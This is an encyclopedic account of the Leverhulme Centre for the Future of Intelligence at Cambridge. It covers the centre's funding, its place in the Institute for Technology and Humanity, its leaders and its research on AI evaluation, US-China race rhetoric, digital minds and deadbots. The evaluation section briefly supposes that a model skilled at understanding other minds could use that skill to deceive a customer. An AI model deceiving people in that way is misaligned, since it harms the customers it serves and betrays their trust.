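# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2024 to 2026: the end of its founding grant and its place in a new Cambridge institute

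## The ten-year grant and the centre it paid for

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, history, literary studies, design and many other fields. Since November 2023 it has been one of three centres in a newer Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). CFI opened in October 2016 with a grant of £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. The money was to be spent over that period rather than invested as an endowment to provide a lasting income, so at the start of 2024 CFI had a little under three years of the grant left.

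### The Trust and its largest awards

The Trust was created by the will of the first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925. He left part of his shares in Lever Brothers, the soap company, to pay for scholarships in research and education, among other causes, and those shares later became shares in Unilever. According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024), the charity held investments of about £4.3 billion at the end of that year, roughly half of them in Unilever, and made 661 grants worth £120 million. It does not fund medicine, which has other large funders, but it funds any other discipline and lets applicants choose their own topics. The idea for an AI centre came from Cambridge, whose proposal won a competition for funding.

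That competition was new. The Leverhulme Trust invited bids in its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) for "Leverhulme Research Centres", each worth up to £10 million over ten years. The Trust's core scheme, the Research Project Grant, currently offers at most £500,000 over five years. The Trust wanted research that mixed disciplines in new ways, carried more risk than usual and might change a whole field. It also hoped the competition would prove popular enough to run regularly. Each university could enter only one bid as lead applicant, and Cambridge's choice of AI suggests that the subject was a priority for the University in 2015.

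Later rounds offered funding on the same scale but spelled out more conditions. The Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Restricted Call*, a notice to Cambridge researchers about one such round, describes funding of up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, under a named director. It also says the Trust asks that a new centre not duplicate work already under way on a comparable scale in another university centre.

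Four bids won in the first round. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) listed CFI alongside centres for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The Trust's board awarded £70 million in total at its last meeting of 2015, and four centres at the full £10 million would account for more than half of that. Cambridge's press release described its grant as "unprecedented", which was true only in that the scheme was new, since three other universities won awards with the same ceiling in the same round.

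### What the money was for

The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the grant on 3 December 2015. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to develop the proposal, gave the fullest account of the practical plans the same day in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. He wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the grant to create about ten new postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London, Berkeley and elsewhere. The founders planned to hire an executive director first, to start in October 2016, with most of the research posts to follow in about April 2017.

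Ten posts is a modest number for a £10 million headline. But the sum works out at £1 million a year at most, across several universities, and what Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed was how long it would last. People who wanted to work on the long-term effects of AI had mostly relied on short grants, and he hoped a decade of funding would help to turn the subject into one where good researchers could expect a lasting career. (The founders also meant to find longer-lasting funds to build on top of the grant.)

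Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became the centre's director. Zoubin Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering and a specialist in machine learning, became deputy director. Much of the proposal took shape at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director.

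### A proposal from CSER, but not a second CSER

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wrote the proposal with help from CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. CSER's notice, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), shares the credit with CRASSH, and *Pioneering intelligent futures*, Trinity College, Cambridge's article about Price's appointment, credits both centres with "pivotal roles". Price said that a bid this ambitious could not have happened without CRASSH. The humanities were therefore part of the design from the start, which helps to explain why a centre that grew out of work on human extinction later employed people who study novels and films about robots.

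CSER and Ó hÉigeartaigh both said that CFI would be a stand-alone centre that would collaborate closely with CSER. CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. CFI would study those concerns too, along with questions unrelated to extinction: what kinds of intelligence there are, how to develop the technology responsibly, and what to do about autonomous weapons and drones, which did not require superintelligence and were already a pressing issue in 2015.

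The weight the centre would give to catastrophic risks is harder to determine, because the emphasis varied with the audience. Writing for the Future of Life Institute's readers, many of whom cared mainly about those risks, Ó hÉigeartaigh put the long-term safety of AI at the core of the new centre and tied it to the research agenda from the institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Cambridge's press release covered opportunities and challenges in both the short and long term. The Trust told its readers that CFI would build a new interdisciplinary field on AI's long-term impacts. These accounts are compatible, but someone who had read only Ó hÉigeartaigh's would have expected a more safety-focused centre than someone who had read only the press release.

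The broader version is closer to what CFI became. Its *About the project* page now lists many subjects, including algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, injustice that AI makes worse, democracy and the natural environment. Extinction is not on the list. CFI's work on the older concern continues mainly in AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme on the long-term effects of AI that it runs with CSER.

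### The spokes, and Oxford's disappearance from the list

CFI calls a partner group at another university a "spoke". It began with three, led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied the prospect of smarter-than-human AI for years before most universities took an interest. Russell is a computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of research on AI safety.

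In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said the funding would let his Oxford institute expand its research considerably. The school was both the institute's parent body and a party to the collaboration. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already leading another Oxford-Cambridge venture, the Strategic AI Research Centre, with money from the Future of Life Institute.

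Today CFI names only Imperial and Berkeley as partners, and so does the University of Cambridge's page for prospective donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. CFI still listed the University of Oxford as a partner in a job advert that closed on 26 February 2023, but by July 2024 it had removed Oxford from its description of itself.

CFI's description does not include a reason for the change. The Future of Humanity Institute's closure in April 2024, within that period, may well explain it, but several accounts of the partnership name the Oxford Martin School and not the institute, and the school did not close. University web pages are also a poor guide to when a collaboration stopped. The Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that connects academics with government, has a page on CFI that still includes Oxford. Joint work could have dwindled well before anyone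 edited the text, or continued for a while afterwards.

### When the ten years end

Neither the Trust nor the University appears to have published an end date for the grant, or an extension to it. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated article for the European Philosophy of Science Association, Price dates the launch to October 2016 and describes the core funding as a ten-year grant. If the ten years ran from the launch, the grant ended in October 2026.

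The count could be off by some months in either direction, since a grant need not start on the day a centre opens. The nearest comparison is Dundee, whose forensic science centre won its award in the same round. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, quoted a university spokesman who put the end of that ten-year grant in July 2026. If CFI's grant started on the same day as Dundee's, it ended in the summer. If it started with the research posts, and those began in April 2017 as Ó hÉigeartaigh expected, the money would last until the spring of 2027. No public information confirms either date, so October 2026 is best treated as an estimate.

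The Leverhulme Trust's accounts show that it made no awards under the Research Centres scheme in 2023 or 2024, so CFI did not receive a second grant from the scheme in those years. The accounts might not show a looser form of extension, such as permission to spend the remaining money over a longer period. The Trust held another round of the scheme, with decisions in March 2025, and one of the three winners, which the Trust describes as a new centre, will study interactions between human life and AI.

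### CFI at the start of 2024

By then CFI had been running for a little over seven years. Its staff size is hard to establish because its description of itself includes no head count. The Centre for Science and Policy's page lists thirteen CFI members, among them research associates, senior research fellows, two assistant professors and an associate director. That page is undated and leaves out CFI's own director, so the figure is only a rough guide to the centre's size in January 2024. CFI was small by the standards of a science department but fairly large for the humanities.

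In the centre's early years, when Price wrote his article, CFI had ten projects, each under an academic leader. Most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, which fits the ten or so posts in the original plan. Some projects were technical, such as those on how to align AI reliably with human values or how to make a machine-learning system's decisions understandable to people. Others were in the social sciences and humanities, including projects on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI. The centre later grouped its projects into broader programmes, including AI:FAR and Kinds of Intelligence, which compares the abilities of machines with those of humans and other animals.

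Two 2023 adverts for posts in the Kinds of Intelligence programme give an idea of the daily work. The first, the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Research Associate to Kinds of intelligence (Fixed Term)*, was for a two-year project with the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries. AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, but an employer can't tell from a benchmark score whether a system could do part of someone's job. The researcher would try to work out which mental abilities a workplace task demands and whether existing AI tests measure them. The advert was for someone who could draw on computer science, the study of language, and animal and developmental psychology.

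The second, the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Research Assistant/ Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, closed in October 2023. It was for a project on the major transitions in the evolution of cognition, which CFI shared with Macquarie University and the Australian National University. The new researcher would join Marta Halina, a Cambridge philosopher of science, and the team behind Animal-AI, a virtual arena in which AI systems attempt tests like those psychologists set for animals. So although one of the original spokes was about to disappear from CFI's web pages, the centre was not short of outside partners, who joined it for individual projects.

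Teaching was the other large change. The 2015 announcements were about research and did not mention degrees. By early 2023 CFI ran a part-time master's course, the MSt, and had recently launched a full-time equivalent, the MPhil. It was also planning a PhD programme and considering further master's degrees and short courses for executives. To manage all this, it advertised a new post for an associate teaching professor who would also be associate director for education. The job was half-time and initially for three years, so the contract of someone who started in 2023 would run until 2026.

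## The move into the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and who leads the centre

On 21 November 2023 the University of Cambridge launched ITH, which brought CFI and CSER together with the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), whose main work is building AI. All three centres already existed, and the University mostly gave them a shared home and director. BBC News, in *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, called ITH a new centre for AI and technology, which could give the impression that Cambridge had started a new research group.

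### Why Cambridge grouped the centres

Stephen Cave, the institute's first director, used history to make the case for it in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the University of Cambridge's launch announcement. He said earlier waves of technology raised incomes and let more people live, but the last industrial revolution also fuelled communism, fascism, colonial expansion and the build-up of greenhouse gases. Change is now faster and larger in scale. Cave thought people in places like the UK had grown used to change and found it hard to imagine that their political systems or relative peace might not last.

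The University responded by bringing people who understand the technology together with people who study history, politics, psychology and ethics. Cave said that lawmakers, for example, risk writing rules for technology that is already out of date unless they have some idea of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, complained that scientists and engineers had done most of the work of building AI, and said she wanted researchers from the humanities and social sciences to inform it.

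These are good reasons for researchers to work together, but weaker ones for creating a new institute. CFI and CSER had collaborated for years without one, and CFI already had technical projects of its own. An institute could add daily contact, a shared administration and perhaps a firmer place in the University. The launch announcements did not mention money or the approaching end of CFI's founding grant.

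The merger does not seem to have drawn any published criticism. Most of the public record comes from the University and the centres, or from journalists who interviewed Cave.

### What each centre brought

CHIA brought engineering to the institute, with researchers working on machine learning, computer vision, robotics and software that handles human language. One of its PhD students, Aleesha Hamid, was developing algorithms for "eye typing", which tracks the gaze of people with severe motor disabilities so that they can communicate. Korhonen also wanted to extend language technology, which then mainly served major languages such as English and Chinese, to at least a thousand more.

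CSER had the widest range of subjects, many of which had little to do with AI, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and very large volcanic eruptions. Its director at the time, Matthew Connelly, was a historian interested in government secrecy. He argued that people planning for AI should learn from the early years of nuclear weapons, but that much of that history is still classified. He was considering a project, of a kind the institute might help with, that would use machine learning to search declassified documents and test whether millions of small pieces of information together reveal the bigger picture.

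CFI contributed philosophers, social scientists, designers and an established master's course. Dorian Peters, an associate director, represented it in the launch announcement. She spent two days a week at Imperial College London, one of CFI's spokes, where she helped engineers put the centre's ideas into practice. In one example, she argued that if the designers of an app give people a good reason for requesting personal information, people will feel they have a choice rather than feel tricked.

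The centres overlap most on AI. CFI and CSER already shared the AI:FAR programme, and some of CHIA's interests are close to CFI's too. According to the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *Cambridge’s CHIA and Caltech’s LCSSP strengthen collaboration on AI and society* (2026), CHIA has signed a three-year agreement with a centre for science and policy at Caltech, with plans for student exchanges and joint research. One of their shared interests is how AI systems reach decisions, which CFI has also studied.

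### What the move changed and what it left alone

The Institute for Technology and Humanity described itself at its launch as an "umbrella structure" under which the centres would continue their own work. Three years later, the centres still have their own names, subjects and heads. The institute's *Academic staff* page lists 27 people, and most of their job titles include the name of a centre. The Caltech agreement is another sign of independence, since CHIA made it in its own name.

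ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of Cambridge's large groupings of faculties and departments. Korhonen is a professor in the University's faculty of languages and linguistics, so the School is a less odd place for robotics and computer vision than it may seem. ITH has an Executive Management Board of directors, and offices at 16 Mill Lane in central Cambridge. On its *About* page, the institute says it encourages the centres to collaborate by putting them in one place.

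The larger practical change was in administration. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), an advertisement for someone to run the institute's offices, lists budgets, recruitment, staff development, grant management and committees among the duties. The manager works with ITH's co-directors but reports to an official of the School. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Rachel Burgess*, a profile of an ITH manager, describes her as responsible for CFI's finances, human resources and governance as well, so CFI does not run a fully separate office.

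ITH spends about £6 million a year across the three centres. CFI's share is not public. Even at its maximum yearly rate, the founding grant could cover at most about a sixth of the institute's current spending. The institute's staff help to manage the money, but raising it is still partly the centres' job. Recent adverts for the heads of both CFI and CSER listed fundraising among the duties.

The University is the legal employer and awards the degrees, as it does elsewhere in Cambridge, but each course is based in one of the centres. *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in the national directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities, lists the courses as of July 2026. CFI has two master's degrees in AI ethics, CSER has an MPhil in global risk and resilience, and CHIA has an MPhil and a PhD in human-inspired AI. The entry does not include the PhD that CFI was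 planning.

ITH's formal status is less clear. When Cambridge creates a department, it publishes a report in its official journal, the *Cambridge University Reporter*. *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024) proposed replacing the Bennett Institute with a new Department of Public Policy. The *Reporter* does not seem to have carried a similar report on ITH, so November 2023 is the best available date for its start, and ITH is probably a looser body than a department. CFI, CSER and CHIA all carried on inside ITH rather than being replaced, as the Bennett Institute was to be.

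### Stephen Cave's two jobs

Cave is a philosopher with a Cambridge PhD who spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat. He writes about the ethics of AI, including the stories people tell about it, and about life extension. (In a 2023 book he debated the philosopher John Martin Fischer on whether people should choose to live forever; Cave was against.)

For a time Stephen Cave directed both CFI and the institute, and his CFI profile lists both titles. This may have made the move easier for CFI, and it gave the centre a closer tie to the institute's leadership than CSER or CHIA had. But it also meant that CFI's director had two other centres to think about.

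Cave now co-directs ITH with Korhonen, and each has kept a senior post in their own centre. Korhonen is still director of CHIA, and Cave is academic director of CFI. Neither co-director comes from CSER, the institute's third centre. ITH does not appear to have announced when or why it went from one director to two, but it had two by late 2025.

### Rachel Adams and a post advertised for one year

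Cave's work for the institute meant that CFI needed someone else to run it from day to day. In October 2025 Cambridge advertised the job as a *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*. The post was for three days a week, for one year from 1 January 2026. It was open only to University staff, who would take it on secondment from their existing jobs.

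The job was large for three days a week. The executive director would lead CFI, oversee its conferences, teaching, fundraising and outside partnerships, and work with its programme heads and the spokes at Imperial and Berkeley. The word "cover" suggests that Cambridge meant the post to fill in for Cave while he co-directed ITH, and had not yet decided to make it permanent.

Rachel Adams took up the post in early 2026. The exact day is not public, because the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) announced in an undated notice that she was starting "this week". Her title, research professor and executive director, matches the advert, and ITH described the division of work between her and Cave in almost the same words as the advert did.

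It is unclear whether Adams holds the post on the advertised terms. ITH did not mention a fixed term, part-time hours or a secondment. Adams also runs an organisation outside Cambridge, the Global Centre on AI Governance, which would fit a three-day week. It is also unclear whether she met the rule about internal candidates. She had an earlier connection with CFI, where the University of Cape Town's *Dr Rachel Adams* profile lists her as a research associate. If that was a paid job, she could have been eligible for a secondment. But the title often refers to an unpaid affiliation, and if hers did, Cambridge must have relaxed the rule or filled the post in some other way.

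Her term ends on 31 December 2026 if the original dates apply, but could run into early 2027 if she serves a full year from her actual start. By early December 2026, neither CFI nor ITH seems to have announced what would happen next. The University could extend her appointment, advertise again or have Cave take back the work. The founding grant runs out at about the same time, which makes it an awkward moment to replace someone whose duties include fundraising.

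Adams comes to CFI from AI governance, the study of the laws, policies and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. According to the UN Global Compact's *Dr. Rachel Adams*, she has degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy. She founded the Africa-based Global Centre on AI Governance and leads its Global Index on Responsible AI and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. She has also advised UNESCO and the Gates Foundation.

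Adams helped to lead the drafting of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, and she wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about the future of global inequality. CFI already studied how AI can make injustice worse, so her experience of writing policy with governments outside Europe and North America may add more to the centre than her subject does. Cave has also worked in government, but as a British diplomat.

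Her published aims for CFI are brief. On her appointment she praised the centre's research across disciplines and said she wanted to help ensure that AI develops "in the public interest". That general aim gives little idea of which projects she would expand or cut. Cave is still the academic director, so her arrival does not by itself mean that the centre's research will turn towards global inequality.

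### The heads of CSER and CHIA

CHIA divides its leadership in much the same way as CFI. Korhonen is director, and Ramit Debnath, a university assistant professor, is executive director. CHIA still called Debnath executive director when it announced the Caltech agreement on 5 November 2026. Korhonen's election to the British Academy in July 2026 does not seem to have affected either of her posts.

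CSER has changed directors since the launch. Connelly, who had come from Columbia University in July 2023, returned there to become vice dean for AI initiatives. CSER's advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, closed on 25 November 2024. Like the later post at CFI, the job was initially for one year. CSER hoped to make it permanent, but only if its new MPhil did well. The new director would also have to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". This was a year after ITH opened, so membership of the institute had evidently not settled CSER's future, and there is little reason to think it settled CFI's.

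The job went to Sonja Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and the effects of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile, she arrived from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. A one-year term would have ended in March 2026, but ITH still named her as director that June, and no later change appears to be public. CSER has not said whether the post is now permanent. Her case shows that a director at ITH can stay beyond the advertised year, so Adams may too.

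## Research from 2024 to 2026

CFI sorted its research into five programmes in 2024 and still lists all five. Two of them, Kinds of Intelligence and AI:FAR, were mentioned above. AI: Narratives and Justice studies how culture shapes the way people see and build AI, and what that means for social justice. AI: Trust and Society studies the effects AI already has on fairness, accountability and democracy. AI: Innovation and Praxis develops practical methods for building beneficial AI and studies the use of AI in creative work.

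The list is only a rough guide to what people at the centre do, and it leaves out Cambridge Digital Minds, one of the newer efforts.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

AI developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and report the share it answers correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong, and it is little help in predicting how the model would do on a different mathematics test. The OECD project that Kinds of Intelligence was hiring for in 2023 was meant to tackle the same problem for workplace tasks.

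In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this. Seven of the paper's authors, including Lexin Zhou, listed CFI as an affiliation. Others came from elsewhere in Cambridge, Microsoft Research Asia, the Polytechnic University of Valencia and six other institutions in Europe and the United States.

They started by writing 18 scales for rating how much each question demands. Ratings run from 0, meaning the question doesn't require the ability at all, to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring a cleverer answer. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised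 a common one. The other is how long a competent person would need to finish it, since ten easy sums are harder to get all right than one but require no more mathematical skill. A separate percentage records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

One example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The paper suggests that the test might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for reasoning about quantities.

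The team collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Paying people to rate them all would have cost too much, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and settled their disagreements. Their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is the maximum.

The team found problems with the benchmarks from the ratings alone, before looking at any model's answers. One benchmark built from civil service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also depend heavily on nearly every other ability. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't show much difference between a good model and a very good one.

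To build a model's ability profile, Zhou and colleagues gave it all the questions and then took the scales one at a time. For each scale they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating, so that the ability they wanted to measure was likely to be the main obstacle. They worked out how often the model succeeded at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is:

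P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the question's demand level, k is how sharply success drops as questions get harder, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of success. The 18 values of a make up the profile.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models the team tested, unlike many measures psychologists use on people.

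The team made profiles for 15 models. Larger models knew more, as expected. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. That last result rests on only about 300 questions, and the authors advise caution about it.

A model's profile is mainly useful for explaining its results, though in principle one can also predict success by comparing the profile with a question's ratings. For example, a model with an ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands 4. The paper's best predictions came from random forests, programs that combine many simple decision trees. The team trained one for each model to estimate its chance of success from a question's ratings and guessability.

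The forecasts were good but far from perfect. The paper measures them by taking one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and asking how often the forecast gave the first a better chance. A coin toss would manage 0.5. The forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of it. An employer with an unusual task is probably in that last position or a worse one. (The averages also give more weight to the more capable models, which were mostly easier to predict.)

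The team also trained a small language model to make predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the forest on familiar tasks. It scored 0.79 on new tasks, and its score fell much further than the forest's on new benchmarks. It also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, whereas the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

All the questions were text, and few involved the changing situations that an AI agent has to handle. Too few were hard, so the strongest models still got a fair share of the level 5 questions right. Newer models have long since overtaken OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, and the profiles are now mostly of historical interest. The method should last longer, because the scales have no upper limit and researchers can add harder questions without much effect on older models' scores.

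A later version came out in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. ADeLe is the name of the rated set of questions. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, still describes 18 scales. CFI shares credit for the method with other institutions. The introduction to Microsoft's *ADeLe* attributes the method to the company's researchers, working with Princeton and Valencia, and doesn't mention Cambridge.

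The link with AI safety is indirect. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors said the method could make AI models safer. It would if people stopped using a model for tasks it was forecast to do badly. But a profile describes a model's abilities and leaves out its tendencies. A model that is good at understanding other minds could use that ability to help a customer or to deceive one. Zhou and colleagues say others could add scales for traits that affect safety.

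### AI:FAR and the race with China

CFI runs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) with CSER. The programme looks for ways to influence AI's most extreme or lasting effects, and works with policymakers and industry to put its recommendations into practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped develop the bid for CFI, is now a professor there.

In a 2025 paper, he called it a fiction that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at most mental tasks. He argued, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of this claim comes almost entirely from the West. The race that does exist is mostly between American companies. Many who warn about China stand to gain from the warning, through investments or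 looser regulation.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the case about China itself in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They said that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They said the government mainly wanted to get existing AI into use across the economy. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, the kind of crash programme that a US congressional commission had recommended for America in 2024.

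Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a follow-up paper, gives more evidence about motives. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill on AI safety testing on the grounds that it would let China take the lead.

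A claim can be true even if people profit from it, and not everyone who believed this one worked in industry. According to Transformer, the officials behind the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Some of the people most worried about China came from the same small field as CFI's founders, so lobbying is at best part of the explanation. The argument therefore depends mostly on what China is doing.

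Ó hÉigeartaigh has good evidence about the Chinese government's plans. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the state has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national push would require. China's latest five-year plan, which came out after his paper, in March 2026, does say the country will explore ways to develop general AI. But the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the world-changing machine many Americans have in mind.

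The argument is weakest on companies, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, acknowledged in written testimony to a US House committee that some Chinese firms talk this way, but said that China's policymakers and its AI industry as a whole care more about competing in other areas, such as model efficiency.

Chinese firms' lower spending seems to support him, but it is weak evidence about what they want, because they may be trying to win and unable to spend more. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings also points out that American export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese labs back.

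Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they did not think a race was under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is more cautious than Ó hÉigeartaigh was. It says it is "far from clear" that the two countries are racing, and that China is not obviously behaving as if they were, at least in public. These researchers cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so they are agreeing with him more than independently confirming his conclusion. All of them also rely on documents that would not mention a secret programme.

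The evidence supports the claim that, as of 2025 and early 2026, the Chinese government was competing hard in AI but was not running a crash programme to reach AGI first. "Fiction" is therefore too strong a word, but the evidence still undercuts the usual argument for speed, that any American delay would let China win.

The argument also matters in practice because American talk of a race could lead China to start racing, a worry that Rendall and colleagues share. In a small example reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new US AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for dominance, had made things harder for people in China arguing for safety rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the two governments to work together on AI's risks, but admit there are obstacles, such as American sanctions on a leading Beijing AI institute and the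 absence of Chinese bodies from the international network of AI safety institutes.

### Cambridge Digital Minds

Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor in the social science of AI, leads Cambridge Digital Minds at CFI. "Digital minds" are AI systems that have experiences or moral standing, or that people may believe have them. Caviola says the initiative aims to prepare society for AI so advanced that it may have a real mind. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced the initiative in a short, undated notice that described its aims but gave no results and named no funder. The initiative will study what digital minds would mean for society, ethics and government, and bring together philosophers, social scientists, AI researchers and policymakers.

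Caviola's reason for starting now is that there is still time to shape the outcome. If large numbers of people decide that their chatbot has feelings, politicians will have to respond even if scientists don't yet know whether it does. It could be a serious mistake either to mistreat a being that can suffer or to give legal protection to a product that feels nothing, which would disadvantage the people who have to deal with it.

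The obvious objection to research on machine consciousness is that nobody has an accepted test for it. Without one, researchers could spend years producing opinions they cannot check. A Cambridge initiative with "digital minds" in its name may also make the idea seem more credible than the evidence warrants. The research also takes resources from work on the harm AI already does to people, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt.

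This objection is much stronger against some of the questions than others. Researchers may be unable for now to determine whether a particular system is conscious, but they can use ordinary social science methods, such as surveys and experiments, to study what people believe about it and how those beliefs affect their behaviour. If the initiative concentrates on people's beliefs and behaviour, it could be useful even if no machine is ever conscious.

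### Imitating the dead

Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, an assistant research professor at CFI, studies "deadbots" and digital immortality more broadly. A deadbot is an AI system that imitates a dead person, usually by learning from the messages and recordings they left behind.

In 2024 she and her CFI colleague Tomasz Hollanek published a paper that used invented but plausible products, called design scenarios, to work out what could go wrong with deadbots. The University of Cambridge summarised the dangers in a press release. Unwanted contact from a deadbot could leave relatives feeling that the dead were stalking them. Even people who at first found comfort in one might come to find the daily conversations exhausting. They might also be unable to switch it off if the person who died had signed a long contract with the company.

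Consent, the usual remedy in technology ethics, doesn't solve the problem of the contract, because the dead person agreed to the service but the person who has to live with it did not. Nowaczyk-Basińska wrote in the University of Helsinki's *Digital immortality* that everyone involved needs protection, and that their needs and wishes often differ. She treats the industry as a high-risk area of AI and wants to turn people's unease about it into specific rules for design and policy. She also wants to stop companies' financial motives from overriding the dignity of the dead.

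Invented scenarios are good for finding problems early, but they can't show how common the problems are, or whether people outside the researchers' circle would see them as problems. Her next project partly answers the second question. According to Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds it, she thought the United States had shaped most of the story about digital immortality. She therefore did fieldwork in Poland, India and China on how people understand death and grief, and which of these technologies, if any, they would accept.

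Local partners helped with the work abroad. Ashoka University's *Digital Afterlives* describes its support for the Indian phase, and the Berggruen Institute's *Imaginaries of Immortality in the Age of AI* covers the Chinese phase, which ran from 21 to 25 April 2025. That phase examined how Chinese philosophy and folk customs affect the technology. Cave, who has a long-standing interest in life extension, took part along with Hollanek. Five days is long enough to hear from thoughtful people and learn which questions were badly put, but too short to establish a single Chinese view of deadbots, if there is one.

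The three countries are still a sensible choice because their religious traditions differ widely. A rule that seems obvious in one, such as letting a family delete a deadbot whenever it likes, could offend people in another, so the fieldwork is more useful to regulators than another set of scenarios from Cambridge would be.

### How much of this is AI safety?

AI:FAR is the only one of the four whose main purpose is AI safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophe or keeping powerful systems under human control. Even there, Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is about political rhetoric and would affect safety through regulation and diplomacy. Safety researchers can use the evaluation work, but employers might use it just as much. Nowaczyk-Basińska's concerns are closer to consumer protection, and Caviola's initiative is partly about whether AI might need protection from people.

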